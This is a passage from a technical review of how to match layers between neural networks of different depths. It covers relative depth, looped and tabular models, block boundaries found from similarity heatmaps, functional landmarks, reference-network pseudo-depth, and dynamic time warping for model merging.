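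Depth may not be the cause of the extra peak, because the larger Image GPT models were also wider and processed images at higher resolution. Training matters too, since a network can go from one peak to two without gaining any layers. Doimo examined saved copies of the 48-block model and found that after 260,000 training steps, the early peak was complete but the later one had not formed. By the end of training, after a million steps, the estimated dimension was about 24 in the dip and 28 at the second peak.

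A single fraction also hides uncertainty about where the dip occurs. Valeriani and colleagues put it at about 0.4 of depth, which would be block 19 of 48, while Doimo reported it after block 23, or 0.48. The analyses used different estimators, and a shallow dip is hard to locate precisely.

Language models may gain peaks as well. In a preliminary test, Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks in Llama-2-70B, but GPT-2 XL showed no sign of a second peak like Image GPT's. In the Llama model, sentences with the same sentiment were most likely to be neighbours at the first dip, at about 0.3 of depth. The first dip may therefore be a better landmark than a fixed fraction of depth, though the evidence comes from only two kinds of model, tested on different data.

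Some informal experiments posted on a web forum found extra peaks with probes. The researcher gave Llama models analogies involving four objects (a seed is to a tree as an egg is to a chicken) and trained classifiers to tell valid analogies from scrambled ones. The layers where the classifiers did best were as follows:

| Model | Layers in model | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |
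| Llama-3.3-70B, first peak | 80 | 12–16 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, second peak | 80 | 25–33 | 0.31–0.41 |

Proportional mapping predicts a peak at layers 29 to 43 of the larger model, which overlaps only with the second peak. Matching by index predicts a peak at layers 10 to 15, which is close only to the first. A researcher could find support for either rule by reporting only the peak that fits it.

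The researcher suggested that the first peak may involve processing the immediate phrase and the second its place in a longer text, though only as one possibility. This was based on a test that placed about 100 words of filler after the objects and read the activations at the end. Information about the objects was then clearest around layer 35 of the larger model, near the second peak.

These results are tentative. The analogy test used only fifty analogies, and the larger Llama was an instruction-tuned version, so size was not the only difference. The double peak was clearest in the attention and MLP outputs, whereas most comparisons between models use the residual stream. The double peak appeared again in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers. It did not appear in DeepSeek-V2.5, a 236-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its MLPs for each token, so large size alone is evidently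 not enough to produce it.

### Layers that run more than once

Looped models, like ALBERT, run the same layers several times, so a layer's position depends on whether you count stored layers or each use of them. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) count each use as a "virtual layer".

Suppose a model runs four layers eight times, giving 32 virtual layers. Its third layer is at 0.75 if a researcher counts only the four stored layers, but it occupies eight positions among the virtual layers, from 3/32 (0.09) to 31/32 (0.97). The positions also depend on how many loops the model runs. The state after four loops is at 0.5 if the model stops after eight loops and at 0.25 if it continues to sixteen, although its activations are the same.

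Blayney and colleagues studied four looped language models using 256 maths problems. Among other things, they measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, from 0 (each token attends to a single token) to 1 (each token attends equally to all the tokens before it). The resulting curve repeated with every loop. In Ouro, a model trained with loops from the beginning, each loop resembled the whole of an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's stages therefore recur in each of Ouro's loops, so stretching the Llama model across all of Ouro's virtual layers would pair the wrong stages.

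A Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped model behaved differently. Its separate opening and closing layers kept the first and last stages, while the loop repeated only the middle stages. To compare it with an ordinary model, a researcher would need to treat the opening layers, one pass through the loop and the closing layers as a complete network. A third model, Huginn, resembled none of the ordinary models. Blayney and colleagues attributed this to Huginn's repeated normalisation of the residual stream, which prevents the very large activations that usually accompany the stages.

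However, later loops differ from earlier ones. In Huginn, probes that predicted the answers to multiple-choice questions became more accurate over roughly the first ten loops, then levelled off. In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens became less accurate in the early layers and then recovered, as if the model were undoing its previous prediction before making a new one. A full description of a layer's position therefore needs two numbers, one for the loop and one for the place within it.

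Coarse sampling can hide the cycle altogether. In the example with 32 virtual layers, readings at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of depth fall at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32, which are each the last layer of a loop. If the model does the same thing in each loop, these readings will be nearly identical, and the researcher will conclude that little changes with depth.

Blayney and colleagues dealt with this by plotting a separate line for each loop on a percentage scale. The lines overlap when the stages repeat from loop to loop, and separate otherwise. In the converted Llama model, the stages stayed in place even when the model ran for more loops than in training. In Ouro they shifted, so a fraction that marked a stage in an early loop did not reliably mark the same stage in a much later one.

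### Work done before position 0

Models that make predictions from tables of data show that stages also depend on what happens before the first numbered layer. These models receive a table in which some rows have labels, and they predict the missing labels. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six of them by skipping, repeating and swapping layers, and by training a separate decoder for each layer to turn its activations into a prediction.

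In most of the models, skipping the first layer did severe damage. Balef and colleagues concluded that early layers convert the encoded input into a form that later layers can use, much as detokenisation does in language models. This stage was weaker in TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process the data more thoroughly beforehand. LimiX-2M and its larger relative LimiX-16M both have 12 layers in their main stack, but LimiX-16M relies more on the first few. Matching their layers by index or by relative depth gives the same pairs, and neither method can correct for this difference.

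TabICL has six transformer blocks in its earlier processing, before a main stack of twelve. The first block of the main stack is at 1/12, or 0.08, if a researcher counts only that stack, and at 7/18, or 0.39, if they count all eighteen blocks. This choice moves the block by almost a third of the scale, far more than the choice between formulas for relative depth does.

The later stages also varied. In some models, the separate decoders stopped improving while the model's own decoder kept improving. Balef and colleagues took this as a sign of prediction ensembling, with the layers converting an existing prediction into a form that the model's own decoder could read. They saw it clearly only in TabPFN v2 and TabPFN 2.5. The choice of decoder also affects where a prediction seems to form, since the separate decoders performed well at much earlier layers than the model's own decoder. A logit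 lens curve can therefore show a late transition even when the information was available many layers earlier.

A layer's importance can change with the task. When the models sorted rows into classes, removing the last layer usually did little harm. When they predicted numbers, the last layer became important in the TabPFN models. Balef and colleagues suggested that this was because the decoder then had to choose among as many as 5,000 possible ranges of values. The last layer is at position 1 in both cases, but its role is different.

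They also trained three small models to test whether different depths need different layers. One had six layers, one had a single layer, and one ran a single layer six times. The looped model performed about as well as the six-layer one with a fifth of the parameters, while the single-layer model without loops did much worse. The looped model uses the same weights on every pass, so if it has stages, they come from changes in the state from one pass to the next. The experiment was small, and similar accuracy does not prove that the looped and six-layer models go through the same intermediate states.

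### Plotting the curves separately

A shared axis can reveal differences between stages as long as each network keeps its own curve. Valeriani and colleagues plotted the three Image GPT models on one relative-depth axis, where the second peak is easy to see in the two larger models. Blayney and colleagues used a percentage scale to show that stages repeat in looped models. Averaging the curves would have hidden the differences in both cases.

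It also helps to plot the same curves twice, counting blocks from the input in one plot and back from the output in the other. The second stage ends after block 7 in both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, so this boundary lines up in the first plot. The third stage ends three blocks before the end of both networks, so that boundary lines up in the second. Together, the plots show that ResNet-101's extra blocks are in the third stage. A researcher who knows the boundaries can also mark them on each curve, or rescale each stage separately.

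But a curve reveals a boundary only if the measured property changes there. The logit lens shows little progress in the first few layers of a language model, so two models' curves could overlap closely even if one model's early mixing stage ends after its first layer and the other's after its fifth. A researcher who looks only at the layers at 0.3 in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 has no curves to inspect, and so no sign that the layers come from different stages.

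## How can layers be matched by block or by functional role?

If the same stage takes up different shares of the layers in two networks, a researcher can line up the stage boundaries and rescale only the layer positions between them. The boundaries can come from the architecture, from groups of layers with similar representations, or from tests of what each layer contributes. In this section, a block is a run of consecutive layers between two boundaries.

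### Rescaling between boundaries

Let $b_k$ be the last layer of block $k$, with $b_0 = 0$. A layer $l$ that comes after $b_k$ and no later than $b_{k+1}$ has this position within its block:

$$p = \frac{l-b_k}{b_{k+1}-b_k}$$

If the other network's blocks end at layers $c_k$, the matching layer is

$$m = c_k + p\,(c_{k+1}-c_k)$$

In an invented example, model A has 24 layers, with block boundaries after layers 6 and 12, and model B has 60 layers, with boundaries after layers 6 and 24. Layer 6 of model A is the end of its first block. Proportional mapping sends it to layer 15 of model B, which is halfway through that model's second block. Block matching sends it to layer 6, the end of model B's first block.

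| Layer in model A | Proportional match in B | Block match in B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 9 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 12 | 30 | 24 |
| 18 | 45 | 42 |
| 24 | 60 | 60 |

Within each block, the method still assumes that matching layers are the same fraction of the way through. It also magnifies mistakes about where a short block ends. If the first boundary in model A were really after layer 7, layer 9 would be 0.4 of the way through the second block instead of 0.5, and its match would move from layer 15 to layer 13.2. The rule that fixes a few layers at each end and rescales the middle is a special case with three blocks, where each outer block has the same length in both networks.

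The formula also requires both networks to have the same blocks in the same order. ResNets meet this condition by design, but in a standard transformer the researcher has to find the blocks first.

### Finding blocks in a similarity matrix

The usual starting point is a heatmap of the similarity between a network's layers. Groups of similar layers appear as bright squares, and a block boundary falls where one square ends and the next begins. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues turned this visual judgement into an algorithm for vision transformers in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (2025). They measured the cosine similarity between each token's activations at every pair of layers. They could compare activations directly because every layer of a transformer writes to the same residual stream.

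Their algorithm gives any candidate block, from layer $i$ to layer $j$, a score $g(i,j)$ equal to the average similarity of all pairs of layers in it, including each layer with itself. It then looks for the division into $k$ blocks with the highest total score. If $D(t,j)$ is the best total for dividing the first $j$ layers into $t$ blocks, then

$$D(t,j) = \max_i \big[ D(t-1,i) + g(i+1,j) \big]$$

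The algorithm tries every possible start for the last block and reuses the best division of the layers before it. It then retraces its choices from the final layer to find the block boundaries.

The researcher chooses $k$, and the algorithm returns that many blocks whether or not the network has them. Suppose that every pair of different layers had the same similarity $s$, so that there were no blocks to find. The score for two blocks of lengths $n_1$ and $n_2$ would be

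$$2s + (1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

This is highest when one block is as short as the algorithm allows. A boundary very close to either end of a network may therefore come from the scoring rule.

For DINOv2 ViT-B, a 12-layer vision transformer, Jacobs and colleagues found these divisions:

| Number of blocks | Layers in each block |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1–7, 8–12 |
| 3 | 1–7, 8–10, 11–12 |
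| 4 | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 |

The boundary after layer 7 appears in all three divisions, which suggests that it is stable. Positions within blocks are less stable. Layer 9 is 0.4 of the way through the second block if there are two blocks and 0.67 of the way through if there are three.

A simpler method looks for sudden changes between neighbouring layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), which selects layers for a technique that speeds up text generation, takes the CKA between every pair of layers and treats each layer's scores as a row $M_l$. The boundary score is the distance between neighbouring rows:

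$$\delta_l = \lVert M_{l+1}-M_l\rVert_2$$

Large peaks mark boundaries, and some networks have one that nearly any method would find. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports such a boundary in a 12-layer masked diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The CKA was 0.938 between layers 4 and 5 but only 0.162 between layers 5 and 6. Layers 6 to 12 had an average similarity of 0.998 to one another. The end of the first block is clear, but layers 6 to 12 are so similar that there is almost no evidence about which of them should match which layer in another network.

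Other boundaries depend on the method. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) compares the splits given by its own criteria with the CKA between neighbouring layers. For a ResNet-18, the split at 7.4 is consistent with the lowest CKA values, at layers 6 and 7. For a VGG-11, CKA is low at the split, at layers 5 and 6, but lowest at layer 4. The similarity measure can matter too. The clustering method in *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) uses cosine similarity by default and switches to CKA when the clusters are degenerate.

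### Similarity without blocks

Residual networks can also appear to have a large late block when they have no blocks at all. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, considered an idealised network in which every layer adds an update of the same typical size, unrelated to all the others. The state after layer $j$ is the sum of $j$ updates, and it shares $i$ of them with the state after an earlier layer $i$. Under their assumptions, the similarity is

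$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_i,h_j) = \frac{i}{j}$$

In a 24-layer network of this kind, layers 1 and 2 would have a CKA of 0.5, and layers 23 and 24 would have a CKA of 0.96. The last layers would form a bright square in the CKA heatmap even though each added as much new material as the first layer. The boundary score $\delta_l$ would fall smoothly from 0.92 to 0.13, with no interior peak.

This gives researchers a baseline for judging boundaries. Accumulation alone produces a gradual rise in the similarity of neighbouring layers, not a sharp drop like the one from 0.938 to 0.162 in the diffusion model. However, the baseline assumes that updates are unrelated. In fifteen of sixteen language models, Gahtan and colleagues found that the states resembled one another more than the baseline predicts, mostly because the updates were correlated.

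### Are similar layers doing the same job?

*CAST* (2025) divides language models into three phases using CKA similarity and concludes that the phases perform fundamentally different operations. Similarity alone cannot support this conclusion, because two layers can reach similar states by different computations, and a layer that makes a small but important change leaves the state looking almost the same.

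Jacobs and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested their blocks in two further ways. First, they replaced layers of DINOv2 with other layers from the same network. Accuracy remained high when the replacement came from the same block but dropped sharply when it came from a different one.

Raptor is a smaller model trained to reproduce the activations of every layer in DINOv2. It has one set of weights per block and applies it repeatedly, so a seven-layer block becomes seven uses of the same weights. When classifying photographs with a linear probe, Raptor kept 96% of DINOv2's accuracy with two blocks and 98% with three. A small additional network adjusted the weights' effects according to depth, so the repeated steps were not quite identical.

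High accuracy shows that one set of weights can imitate a run of layers, but not that the boundaries are in the right place. A comparison on a smaller set of photographs gives better evidence about the boundaries, because Raptor models with boundaries from the algorithm often did better than models with random boundaries by more than one standard deviation.

They also found that the blocks depend on training. Some vision transformers train with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random so the network learns to work without them. Skipping layers more often made the layers more similar and easier for Raptor to imitate. Two networks with the same architecture could therefore have different blocks.

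In language models, similarity is a less reliable guide to function. Kim and Lim measured how much one layer changes what the next one does and compared this interaction with CKA similarity in seven models. Pairs of layers with more similar states tended to interact less, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. They then removed runs of two to four layers to test whether similarity predicted which layers a model could do without. It generally did in the Pythia models, but not in Amber-7B. Removing Amber's most similar pair of neighbouring layers raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing its least similar pair raised it only to 26.9.

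### Landmarks from tests of function

Researchers can instead place boundaries where the results of a functional test change. Three kinds of test are common:

- **Skipping a layer.** The researcher runs a text through the model twice, the second time with one layer left out, and measures how much the later layers' contributions change.
- **Reading out a prediction.** The landmark is the layer where the logit lens starts to give something like the final prediction.
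- **Training a probe.** The landmark is the layer where a chosen property becomes easy to predict. If the accuracy curve is nearly flat at the top, the first layer to come close to the maximum is a steadier landmark than the maximum itself.

Csordás and colleagues applied the first two kinds of test to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using maths problems. For the skipping test, let $\bar h$ be the state when the model runs without an earlier layer. The relative change in the contribution of layer $l$ is

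$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert_2}$$

Several measurements changed at around the middle of the model. Each layer's contribution dropped sharply in size relative to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between the contribution and the stream went from mostly negative to positive, which suggests that layers stopped erasing existing features and began strengthening them. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the computations for later tokens. The logit lens predictions also began to match the model's final prediction at about this point.

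Skipping a layer in the second half still changed the prediction for the current token. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, while the second half mainly refines the current prediction. They cite similar evidence from earlier work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that the accuracy of linear probes rose quickly in the first half of language models and only slightly after that.

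Because the tests agree, this transition is a better landmark than a change in any single curve, although the tests are not fully independent. Each layer receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, so removing a contribution that is small compared with the stream will usually have little effect on later layers. When layers' relative contribution drops, the effect of skipping them is therefore likely to drop too. Agreement with the logit lens is more informative, because small updates don't necessarily move the state towards the final prediction.

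The drop in contributions was also near the middle in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and in the 405B version, which has 126. In the three models, the drop is at about layers 16, 40 and 63, whereas matching by index would have put it at the same layer number in all of them. For this landmark, block matching and relative depth give nearly the same result within the Llama family. It is unclear whether the match is exact, because the transition covers several layers and its position is described only as "near the middle".

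### Effective depth

The part of a model before such a transition is sometimes called its effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, replaced judgement by eye with numerical thresholds and applied them to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. They used three definitions of the transition:

- The cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream turns from negative to positive.
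- The KL divergence, a measure of how far the logit lens prediction is from the final one, falls below half its maximum.
- The five most likely tokens under the logit lens overlap with the final five by more than 0.3.

The table gives their results for four base models on grade-school maths problems, with layers counted from 1 and relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers in model | Cosine changes sign | Divergence halves | Overlap exceeds 0.3 |
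|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 17 (0.61) | 23 (0.82) | 24 (0.86) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 12 (0.43) | 24 (0.86) | 25 (0.89) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 (0.65) | 41 (0.85) | 46 (0.96) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 47 (0.73) | 58 (0.91) | 60 (0.94) |

Hu and colleagues concluded that effective depth is a stable fraction of total depth. The fraction is roughly stable under each definition, apart from the 7B model's early change of sign, but the transition falls at very different layers depending on the definition. In the 48-layer model, it is at layer 31 by one definition and layer 46 by another. A researcher who used different definitions for two models could therefore find an apparent mismatch where none exists.

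Even with one definition, the landmarks are too noisy for exact matching. The cosine changes sign at 0.61 of depth in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest. Proportional mapping would match layer 17 of the smallest model to layer 39 of the largest, whereas matching by this landmark gives layer 47. But in the instruction-tuned versions of the same two sizes, the fractions were nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.73. The fraction for the 7B model varied even more between tasks, from 0.43 on these problems to 0.61 on everyday reasoning questions and competition maths. These differences are too large for the results to show whether the transition stays at the same fraction of depth as models grow.

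Thresholds can also fail completely. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the divergence halved at layer 2 on grade-school maths, layer 21 on everyday reasoning questions and layer 25 on competition maths. The model probably did not do most of its computation for grade-school maths in two layers. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that the definitions were unstable, especially those based on the logit lens.

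Gahtan and colleagues use "effective depth" for something else, namely a count of how many distinguishable states a model goes through. Their formula is equivalent to dividing 1 by the average value in the model's own CKA heatmap, diagonal included:

$$\frac{L^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathrm{CKA}(h_i,h_j)}$$

The result would be 1 if all the states were identical and $L$ if they had nothing in common. In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30. The idealised network with unrelated updates scores $2L/(L+1)$, which is always less than 2, although none of its layers repeats another's work, so a score near 2 doesn't mean that a 64-layer model needs only two layers. The number describes the whole network and doesn't locate any boundary within it, so it cannot serve as a landmark.

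### When landmarks move

A model's family affects where its landmarks fall. Curth and colleagues used the logit lens to find where language models began to give a family relationship, such as "aunt", as the next word in their stories. This happened around two-thirds of the way through the layers in every model. The exact position was consistent within each model family but differed between families, with Phi-4 the earliest and the Qwen2.5 models the latest. Relative depth would therefore match this landmark better between two Qwen2.5 models than between Qwen2.5 and Phi-4.

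The layers a model uses for a task can also depend on the prompt. Curth and colleagues swapped activations between versions of a story that differed in one relationship, to see at which layer information about that relationship reached the final token. With longer chains of relationships, models generally used more layers to combine the information and started combining it earlier. Neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found a clear effect of difficulty, but they averaged over whole answers. Curth and colleagues looked at a single answer token, which makes small shifts easier to detect.

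Which layers seem important can depend on how researchers score the answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on a standard set of exam questions. When they compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write out answers to the same questions, removing middle and late layers also substantially lowered their scores.

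Some functions are spread over several layers. On grade-school maths, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Matching models by a single "reasoning layer" would mean choosing one of these three. Most of the damage from removing layer 35 came from a few attention heads, so a whole layer may be the wrong unit to match.

In protein models, a landmark can also appear twice, or early in the network instead of late. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the skipping test to 26 models from seven families. In general, skipping a late layer had little effect on the layers after it, as in Llama. But models that do not process proteins strictly from left to right had two regions where skipping a layer had little effect, one early and one late. In ESM3, the weakest effects were mainly in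 the earliest layers. A landmark defined as the first layer with a small skipping effect would therefore fall in the late region in some models and the early region in others.

For left-to-right models, Siji and colleagues skipped a layer for the earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. The other models don't process tokens from left to right, so the researchers hid 15% of each protein, skipped the layer at some positions and measured the effect at hidden positions elsewhere. The two tests may not detect a transition at exactly the same point.

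Some models show the landmark in one test but not in another. Csordás and colleagues found no drop in contributions halfway through Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers. Its early layers seemed not to build on one another's results from previous tokens, and the model started to combine information from those tokens only at around layer 40. Skipping late layers still had little effect on later tokens. A researcher could use the skipping test to place a boundary, but it would not mark the same change as in Llama.

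### Using a reference network as a ruler

Researchers can avoid choosing boundaries altogether by comparing every network with the same reference network. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, used the image classifier VGG-16 as a ruler for the visual areas of the mouse brain. They defined the pseudo-depth of a representation $X$ as the layer of VGG-16 most similar to it:

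$$d(X) = \arg\max_i \; \mathrm{similarity}(X, \text{VGG-16}_i)$$

A brain area has no layer number, so pseudo-depth can place it but relative depth cannot. Shi and colleagues first checked the method on artificial networks. They found that about 1,000 recorded units were enough to recover the right layer of VGG-16 itself, but a reliable similarity score required about 2,000. Early layers of VGG-19 matched early layers of VGG-16, and late layers matched late ones.

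The VGG-19 check cannot show whether pseudo-depth is better than relative depth. Both networks have five stages, each ending in a pooling layer. The pooling layers are layers 3, 6, 10, 14 and 18 in VGG-16 and layers 3, 6, 11, 16 and 21 in VGG-19. Proportional mapping places VGG-19's pooling layers at VGG-16 positions 2.6, 5.1, 9.4, 13.7 and 18, each within one layer of its block match. The similarity curves were often too flat to separate neighbouring layers, so a difference this small would be hard to see.

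Shi and colleagues used recordings of mouse responses to 118 photographs. All six visual areas had pseudo-depths near the middle of VGG-16. The primary visual area came earlier than the others, which had no clear order. They took this as evidence that the mouse's higher visual areas work largely in parallel instead of forming a long sequence.

Part of the result could reflect the size of the region each unit responds to rather than the complexity of what it detects. On one of the two similarity measures, larger images moved the pseudo-depths to later layers of VGG-16. But the pseudo-depths stayed in the middle of the network when the researchers halved or doubled the image size, so the main finding is fairly secure. The early position of the primary area is less certain, because its neurons respond to smaller regions than neurons in the other areas do. The general pattern also held when the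 researchers measured pseudo-depth with AlexNet, ResNet-18 or other copies of VGG-16.

Every representation has a most similar layer, even if it resembles none of them closely. Two areas had particularly low similarity scores at every layer, and Shi and colleagues suggested that they might do a different kind of processing. Their pseudo-depths are less informative than those of the other areas, so a study should report the similarity score along with the position.

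Two representations can also have the same pseudo-depth without resembling each other. For example, one layer might record only the shape of an object and another only its colour, in a set of images where shape and colour are unrelated. If a layer of the reference network records both equally strongly, its CKA with each of the two layers would be about 0.71, but the CKA between those two layers would be 0. A researcher who uses the ruler to match two artificial networks could detect this problem by comparing the matched layers directly.

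### Circular matches

Layers matched by their results on a test will necessarily agree on that test. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0 to 100% in two networks, but faster in one than in the other. Pairing layers with equal accuracy will make the two curves coincide, even if the layers have nothing else in common. Matching the networks at a single landmark has a weaker effect, but it still forces the curves to agree at that point.

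A second measurement helps only if it differs enough from the first. Hu and colleagues use two logit lens definitions that both depend on the same intermediate predictions, so models aligned by one would tend to agree on the other. It would be more convincing to choose landmarks with the skipping test and then check whether linear maps between the matched layers have lower errors than maps between layers at the same relative depth.

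Block matching also has an advantage because it can bend the alignment at each boundary, and an extra bend may improve the fit by chance if the researcher chooses it after seeing the results. Random boundaries, like those Jacobs and colleagues gave some of their Raptor models, are a suitable control. If they predict the other network's activations as well as the measured boundaries do, the measured blocks do not explain the improved match.

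## Can the matching be inferred from the activations?

Block boundaries and hand-chosen landmarks both depend on a researcher's decision about where to look. The alternative is to score every pair of layers and use an algorithm to find the matching. The result then depends on both the scores and the algorithm's rules, and some rules almost determine the matching in advance.

### Best-match search

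The simplest rule pairs each layer with the most similar layer of the other network:

$$m^*(l) = \arg\max_m S(X_l, Y_m)$$

*DQ-Whisper* (2023) uses a rule of this kind to compress a speech recognition model. Each layer of a small "student" network learns from whichever layer of the large model currently has the lowest squared error.

Suppose network A has three layers, network B has five, and these are the costs of pairing them (low for similar layers):

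| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the search starts from A, the pairs are A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B5, and layers B3 and B4 are unmatched. If it starts from B, layers B2, B3 and B4 all pair with A2. The average mismatch is 0.10 starting from A and 0.14 starting from B, so the search gives no single score for how well the two networks match.

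*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) lists these faults and adds another. A very wide layer has enough dimensions to partly overlap with almost any representation, so it may be the best match for many layers that are largely unrelated to it.

Best-match search also chooses each match independently, so a single wrong value can put the matches out of order. Suppose noise lowered the measured dissimilarity between A1 and B4 from 0.9 to 0.1. The best match for B4 would then be A1, even though the earlier layers B2 and B3 both match A2.

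### Monotone alignment

Dynamic time warping prevents this by choosing all the pairs together. Speech researchers developed it to compare recordings of people speaking at different speeds (*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, 2026), and it is now a general tool for comparing time series. When applied to networks, it treats layers as moments in time. It finds the path through the cost table with the lowest total, starting at the first pair of layers and ending at the last. Each step moves forward by one layer in A, in B or in both.

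The algorithm doesn't need to try every path. Let $c(i,j)$ be the cost of pairing layer $i$ of A with layer $j$ of B, and let $D(i,j)$ be the cost of the cheapest path that ends at that pair. The path must have arrived from one of three neighbouring cells, so

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

This is dynamic programming, which stores the answers to smaller problems, as the block-finding algorithm of Jacobs and colleagues does. The work grows with the product of the two lengths, as *Deep Declarative Dynamic Time Warping for End-to-End Learning of Alignment Paths* (2023) explains. For networks with 28 and 80 layers, the algorithm fills in only 2,240 cells. For the small example, it gives these totals:

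| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| A3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The lowest total for a complete path is 0.7. Tracing that path back from the last cell pairs A3 with B5, then A2 with B4, B3 and B2, and finally A1 with B1. Midpoint proportional mapping would pair B1 and B2 with A1, B3 with A2, and B4 and B5 with A3, for a total of 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.4. Network B seems to spread the work of A2 over three layers while doing the work of A1 and A3 in one layer each.

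In this clean example, best-match search from B's side gives the same pairs, but the two methods differ when the scores are noisy. If the cost of A1–B4 fell to 0.1, as above, the lowest-cost path would not change. A path cannot skip layers, so one that used this cell would also have to pair A1 with B2 and B3.

The cost of the next-best path shows how clearly the data determine the alignment. Here, that path matches B4 to A3 instead of A2 and costs 1.0. If A3–B4 had cost 0.25 instead of 0.5, the path would have cost 0.75, and it would be much less certain which B layer is the last one matched to A2, though the algorithm would still return a single path.

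The method assumes that corresponding layers come in the same order, that the first layers match, that the last layers match, and that every layer has a counterpart. The last assumption fails if a deeper network does something that the shallower one never does. Suppose B had two further layers that resembled nothing in A. The path would have to pair them with A3 anyway, and only the high dissimilarity of those pairs would reveal the problem. Researchers should therefore check the dissimilarity of each pair along the path as well as the total. They can also let the path skip a layer for a fixed penalty, but the size of the penalty then affects which layers count as unmatched.

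### Uses in model merging

Researchers who merge two trained networks have to decide which layers to combine, and several teams have used variants of this method to choose them. In *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) match each layer of the shallower network to a different layer of the deeper one, keeping the layers in order and leaving the deeper network's other layers unmatched. They fix the first and last pairs and choose the rest to minimise dissimilarity, measured as one minus CKA.

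In *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead divide the deeper network into as many segments as the shallower network has layers. They tried choosing the segments by comparing only the last layer of each segment with the corresponding layer in the shallower network, and by comparing every layer in the segment with it.

On the example costs, these rules give different results:

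| Rule | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint proportional mapping | A1 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A3 |
| Dynamic time warping | A1 | A2 | A2 | A2 | A3 |
| Segments, comparing every layer | A1 | A2 | A2 | A2 | A3 |
| Segments, comparing last layers only | A1 | A2 | A3 | A3 | A3 |
| One partner per layer of A | A1 | A2 | – | – | A3 |

Comparing only the last layers puts B3 and B4 in the same segment as B5, because the calculation doesn't include how closely B3 and B4 match the other network's layers. In experiments with image networks, Xu and colleagues found that comparing every layer often produced better merged networks.

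A third variant includes relative depth in the rule itself. Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, look for the path with the highest total CKA and subtract a penalty for steps that advance in only one network. The penalty is proportional to

$$\left|\frac{i}{L_A} - \frac{j}{L_B}\right|$$

so it grows as the path moves away from proportional mapping. This discourages extreme stretching, but it also means that a nearly proportional path is partly a product of the penalty. Adding up similarities instead of costs creates a further problem, because a path with more cells can collect a higher total. A detour through a cell with a similarity of 0.8 pays off unless the penalty is large enough to cancel it. The networks in their experiments had only two or three layers, so with both ends fixed there was little left to infer.

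Merging experiments offer a few tests of whether an inferred alignment is better than a simpler one. Nguyen and colleagues merged two small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with five and three hidden layers. With both ends fixed, the only open question was where to match the middle layer of the smaller network. Their algorithm chose layer 2 of the larger network, while proportional mapping gives layer 3. The table shows the accuracy of the merged network, in per cent, for three ways of making the depths equal:

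| Match for the middle layer | Adding layers | Merging layers (sum) | Merging layers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 (inferred) | 92.5 | 94.0 | 92.4 |
| Layer 3 (proportional) | 90.9 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| Layer 4 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 90.3 |

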